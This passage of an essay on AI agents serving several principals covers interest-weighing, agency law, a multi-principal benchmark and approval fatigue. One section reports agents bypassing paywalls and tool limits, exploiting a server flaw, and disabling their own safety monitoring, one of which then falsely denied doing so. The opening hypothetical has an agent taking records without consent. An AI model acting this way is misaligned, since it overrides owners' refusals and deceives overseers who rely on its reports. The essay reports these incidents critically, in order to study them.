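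The agent's choice depends heavily on which actions the set F contains. Suppose that F contains every action the agent could physically take, and that the agent gives the researcher and the five companies equal weight. The agent thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that sharing would cost the retailer $10,000 and a 25 per cent chance that it would cost $70,000. The expected cost to the retailer is $25,000, which brings the total for all five companies to $65,000. Since the dataset is worth $100,000, the agent would take the retailer's records without consent or compensation, despite the one-in-four chance that the retailer would lose $70,000.

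Weighing interests also rewards exaggeration. A retailer that knew how the agent decided could claim a loss of $200,000 and block the project. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem. In an assistance game, a machine tries to help people without knowing at first what they want, and learns from what they do. When it serves several people with different aims, each may act misleadingly to pull its decision their way. The paper explores how far people are discouraged from misleading the machine when doing so leaves them worse off. Someone who must accept a worse option to create a false impression has less reason to try than someone who only has to fill in a form.

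Yang and colleagues avoid the first problem by putting firm rules into F. Their agent may not put a junior person's request ahead of a conflicting one from someone senior, or reveal private information to anyone without authorisation. If F also excludes taking records without the owner's consent, the agent can weigh interests only when choosing among permitted actions, such as sending the results to all five companies or only to the researcher. It seems right to limit weighing to those choices, since the agent's estimates of other people's losses are too unreliable to justify overriding a refusal.

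### Borrowing the duties of human agents

Kolt draws on the law governing human agents such as lawyers and estate agents, who have long worked for several people at once. Under that law, an agent must interpret instructions reasonably, according to what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask for clarification. But a principal who must explain everything gains little from having an agent. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to ask.

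There is more than one legal way to handle principals with conflicting interests. A trustee may have to treat all beneficiaries impartially. Another method is to get every principal's consent, but Kolt considers this highly impractical, if not impossible, for an AI system with thousands or millions of principals. Getting consent from two or three is often easy. If the researcher and her co-director disagree about keeping farm names, the agent can ask them both to decide before it deletes anything.

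Agency law also has a narrow exception for emergencies. An agent normally needs some sign of the principal's consent before appointing a subagent, but may appoint one without it if this is necessary to protect the principal's interests and the agent cannot reach her. A slow reply from the retailer would not qualify. The delay may disappoint the researcher, but it would not cause any harm that she hired the agent to prevent.

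These duties fit the situation better than a ranking does because they cover how to read an instruction and when to ask. But an agent owes most of them to its principal. The retailer can expect the researcher's agent to be honest with it, but not loyal to it. Property, contract and privacy law protect the retailer.

### How well do models follow such rules?

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of three tasks in which one assistant serves several people.

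In the first task, the assistant receives conflicting requests and must choose which to follow. For example, a chief executive might halt development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it. One score measures how well the assistant chooses, counting it as a mistake to accept a request it should reject or reject one it should accept. Another measures whether it then carries out the right requests correctly.

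In the second, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, that only certain people may see. Some people without access invent authorisations or pretend to be someone else. The researchers score how well the assistant protects the data and how well it serves people entitled to see the data.

In the third, the assistant arranges a meeting. It has to find out when each person is free, notice who has not replied and propose a time that suits every required participant. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

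| Model | Choosing requests | Carrying them out | Protecting data | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
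| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The better models apply a known order of authority well, though they are less accurate when people's requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out requests correctly 94.2 per cent of the time when they were compatible and 86.8 per cent of the time when they conflicted.

The middle columns show two opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever revealed protected data but often failed people entitled to an answer. If a company used it to handle requests for records, some permissions the company had already granted would have no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly all authorised users but leaked far more protected data. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did well on both measures, so a developer does not have to accept one error to avoid the other.

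Protection also weakened as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A persistent requester may therefore get a holder's agent to agree to something the holder would have refused.

Arranging a meeting is the most similar of the three tasks to collecting consents, because every required participant can rule out a time and some have not yet answered. It was also the hardest. Even GLM-5.3 failed in about a fifth of cases, and its success rate fell from 85.2 to 75.0 per cent when participants revealed only part of their availability at first. Success was less likely with larger groups. Llama 3 70B often chose a time before asking everyone, and once announced a consensus on a time that a participant had clearly said was impossible. An agent that did the same when collecting permissions might treat the retailer's silence as consent.

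Yang and colleagues invented the people and the companies, and another model played the users in the second and third tasks. Meeting results changed depending on which model played the users. The benchmark supplies the correct order of authority, whereas a real agent may have to work out who is in charge. Yang and colleagues stress that their ranking is only a test setting. They argue that in real use, authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that people should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

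### When agents carry on without permission

In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described failures opposite to gridlock, in which agents went ahead when they should have stopped.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and sometimes used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Claude also submitted sensitive forms on real websites and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department it might have information about a homicide.

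Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, describes a case much like the retailer's. Claude requested a token for a dashboard of total vote counts without any person's authorisation. The counts are public, but access through the dashboard normally requires a fee. Claude did not see or change any voter registration records, and Anthropic has since added safeguards.

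Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents disabled the company's own safety monitoring. One agent had been told not to send messages while searching old conversations. During a repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to turn off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it had not. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had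 no satisfying explanation.

Both OpenAI agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them, so a reminder to think about permission might not have helped. The agents needed to ask the person who gave the instruction whether it covered the step they were about to take.

Singh draws on a distinction between doing wrong, by acting without the necessary consent, and being culpable, by acting without believing that consent exists. An agent that sincerely misreads an instruction may not be culpable, but the party whose consent was needed suffers the same loss. Developers should therefore check whether permission existed, as well as whether the agent's reasoning looked sincere.

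The companies published individual cases, so we can't tell from them how often agents behave this way. Even a few cases may have a wide effect, because they give site owners a reason to block every agent, including those that would have asked for permission.

An agent that has been refused a permission can try another route, provided that route doesn't use the thing the holder refused to provide. If it gives up at the first obstacle, it will leave worthwhile projects undone. Suppose a wholesaler will not share its records. The agent can substitute the haulier's records if they contain the same dates and it has permission to use them, but obtaining the wholesaler's records through an unprotected link would override the refusal.

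### When people approve without reading

An agent can lower the risk of misreading an instruction by asking its principal before every step, but frequent requests can lead the principal to approve out of habit. Singh's conditions for valid consent include that the person acts freely, has true and complete beliefs, pays attention, and has not been misled. People who click through long software licences often meet few of these conditions, partly because they cannot negotiate the terms.

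In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the permission screens that phones then showed when someone installed an app. Only 3 per cent of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Similarly, a review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

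Suppose one in ten of an agent's requests should be refused. If the user reads every request carefully, she will approve none of the bad ones. If she reads only 17 per cent of them and approves the rest automatically, 8.4 per cent of the requests she approves will still be bad, compared with 10 per cent of all requests. Her approval is then a very weak check, although the record would show that she consented each time.

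Figures for AI agents are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Users may not have been paying attention, or the requests they approved may have been harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step, which may protect them better if they notice problems before the agent does something irreversible.

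People do heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Firefox users continued past about a tenth of malware and phishing warnings, while Chrome users continued past about 70 per cent of warnings about insecure connections. A warning's design and the danger it describes seem to affect how people respond, so an agent should save its questions for steps where the answer matters. In the food-safety example, it would ask the researcher before spending money, sending records to a new recipient or accepting legal terms, but not before opening each public web page.

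### Four consents and one silence

No experiment has tested a complete procedure for an agent that lacks one consent out of five. Some of the steps below are based on evidence, mostly from studies of people, and the others on judgement.

The agent should first check whether it needs the retailer's records at all. The wholesaler's dispatch notes might show which shop received each batch. Suppose a study that follows the food only as far as the shop door is worth $70,000 to the researcher, and the other four companies' costs come to $40,000. The gain is then $30,000, which is less than the $50,000 from the full study but far better than nothing. Winn and McCarter's land-assembly experiments provide good evidence for this step, since a less valuable substitute plot roughly halved the losses. The researcher should decide whether the smaller study is good enough, because it changes what she asked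 for.

If the agent does need the retailer, it should ask for as little as possible. It could trace the food with just batch numbers and delivery dates, without suppliers' names or prices. If those prices are the reason sharing would cost the retailer $70,000, the narrower request might cost it only $10,000. The five companies' total cost would then fall from $110,000 to $50,000, and the project would become worthwhile. The evidence for this step is indirect. Life scientists who refused to share materials most often blamed the effort of producing them, which suggests that smaller requests would be refused less often, but nobody has tested this on requests from AI agents.

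The agent should then send one request to someone at the retailer with the authority to answer. The request should name the researcher, list the records, explain who will see them and give a date by which she needs a reply, so the retailer knows when the agent will stop waiting. The agent should not treat silence as consent unless the retailer has already agreed to presumed consent or the law imposes it. Preferring one careful request to ten reminders is a judgement, but the evidence on repeated approval requests supports it.

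In the same message, the agent should offer the retailer terms, such as the $12,000 that each of the other companies is due to receive, plus access to the finished dataset. Every payment should depend on all five companies taking part, a condition that helped groups reach agreement in laboratory bargaining. The retailer might still hold out for more, so the agent should not reveal that the researcher could pay it up to $52,000, and should ask her before going above the limit she has set.

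If the retailer says no, the agent could reasonably ask once more with a real change, such as leaving out a category of records the retailer objected to, but it should not keep rewording the request or look for a more agreeable employee. If the sales manager agrees and the legal department refuses, the agent should ask the company who decides, and leave the records alone until it knows. If the researcher thinks the law lets her use the information without the retailer's consent, she should take legal advice and make that decision herself, and the agent should not act before she does. These are judgements about fair conduct, and no experiment shows how many projects would be saved or lost by following them.

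When the date passes without a reply, the agent should report to the researcher. Kolt notes that agency law requires agents to make a reasonable effort to give their principals the facts that matter. The report should say whom the agent asked, what it offered, and that the retailer gave no answer rather than a refusal. The researcher might know someone there, or prefer to wait. An accurate report also keeps her from believing that her dataset is complete when part of it is missing, a danger illustrated by the false denial in OpenAI's case.

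If she has no better idea, the agent should stop. It should cancel the conditional agreements with the other four companies and delete any records they sent for the combined study, unless they agree to the smaller one. Stopping should not depend only on the agent's judgement. Yang and colleagues argue for authorisation checks outside the model, so that a system the agent cannot alter blocks access without permission.

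The agent should also keep a short record of why the project ended. Abandoned projects have always been hard to count, which is one reason the findings of the patent surveys are so open to dispute. If many agents kept such records and their principals were willing to share them, researchers could measure how often a single missing consent stops work that everyone else had agreed to.
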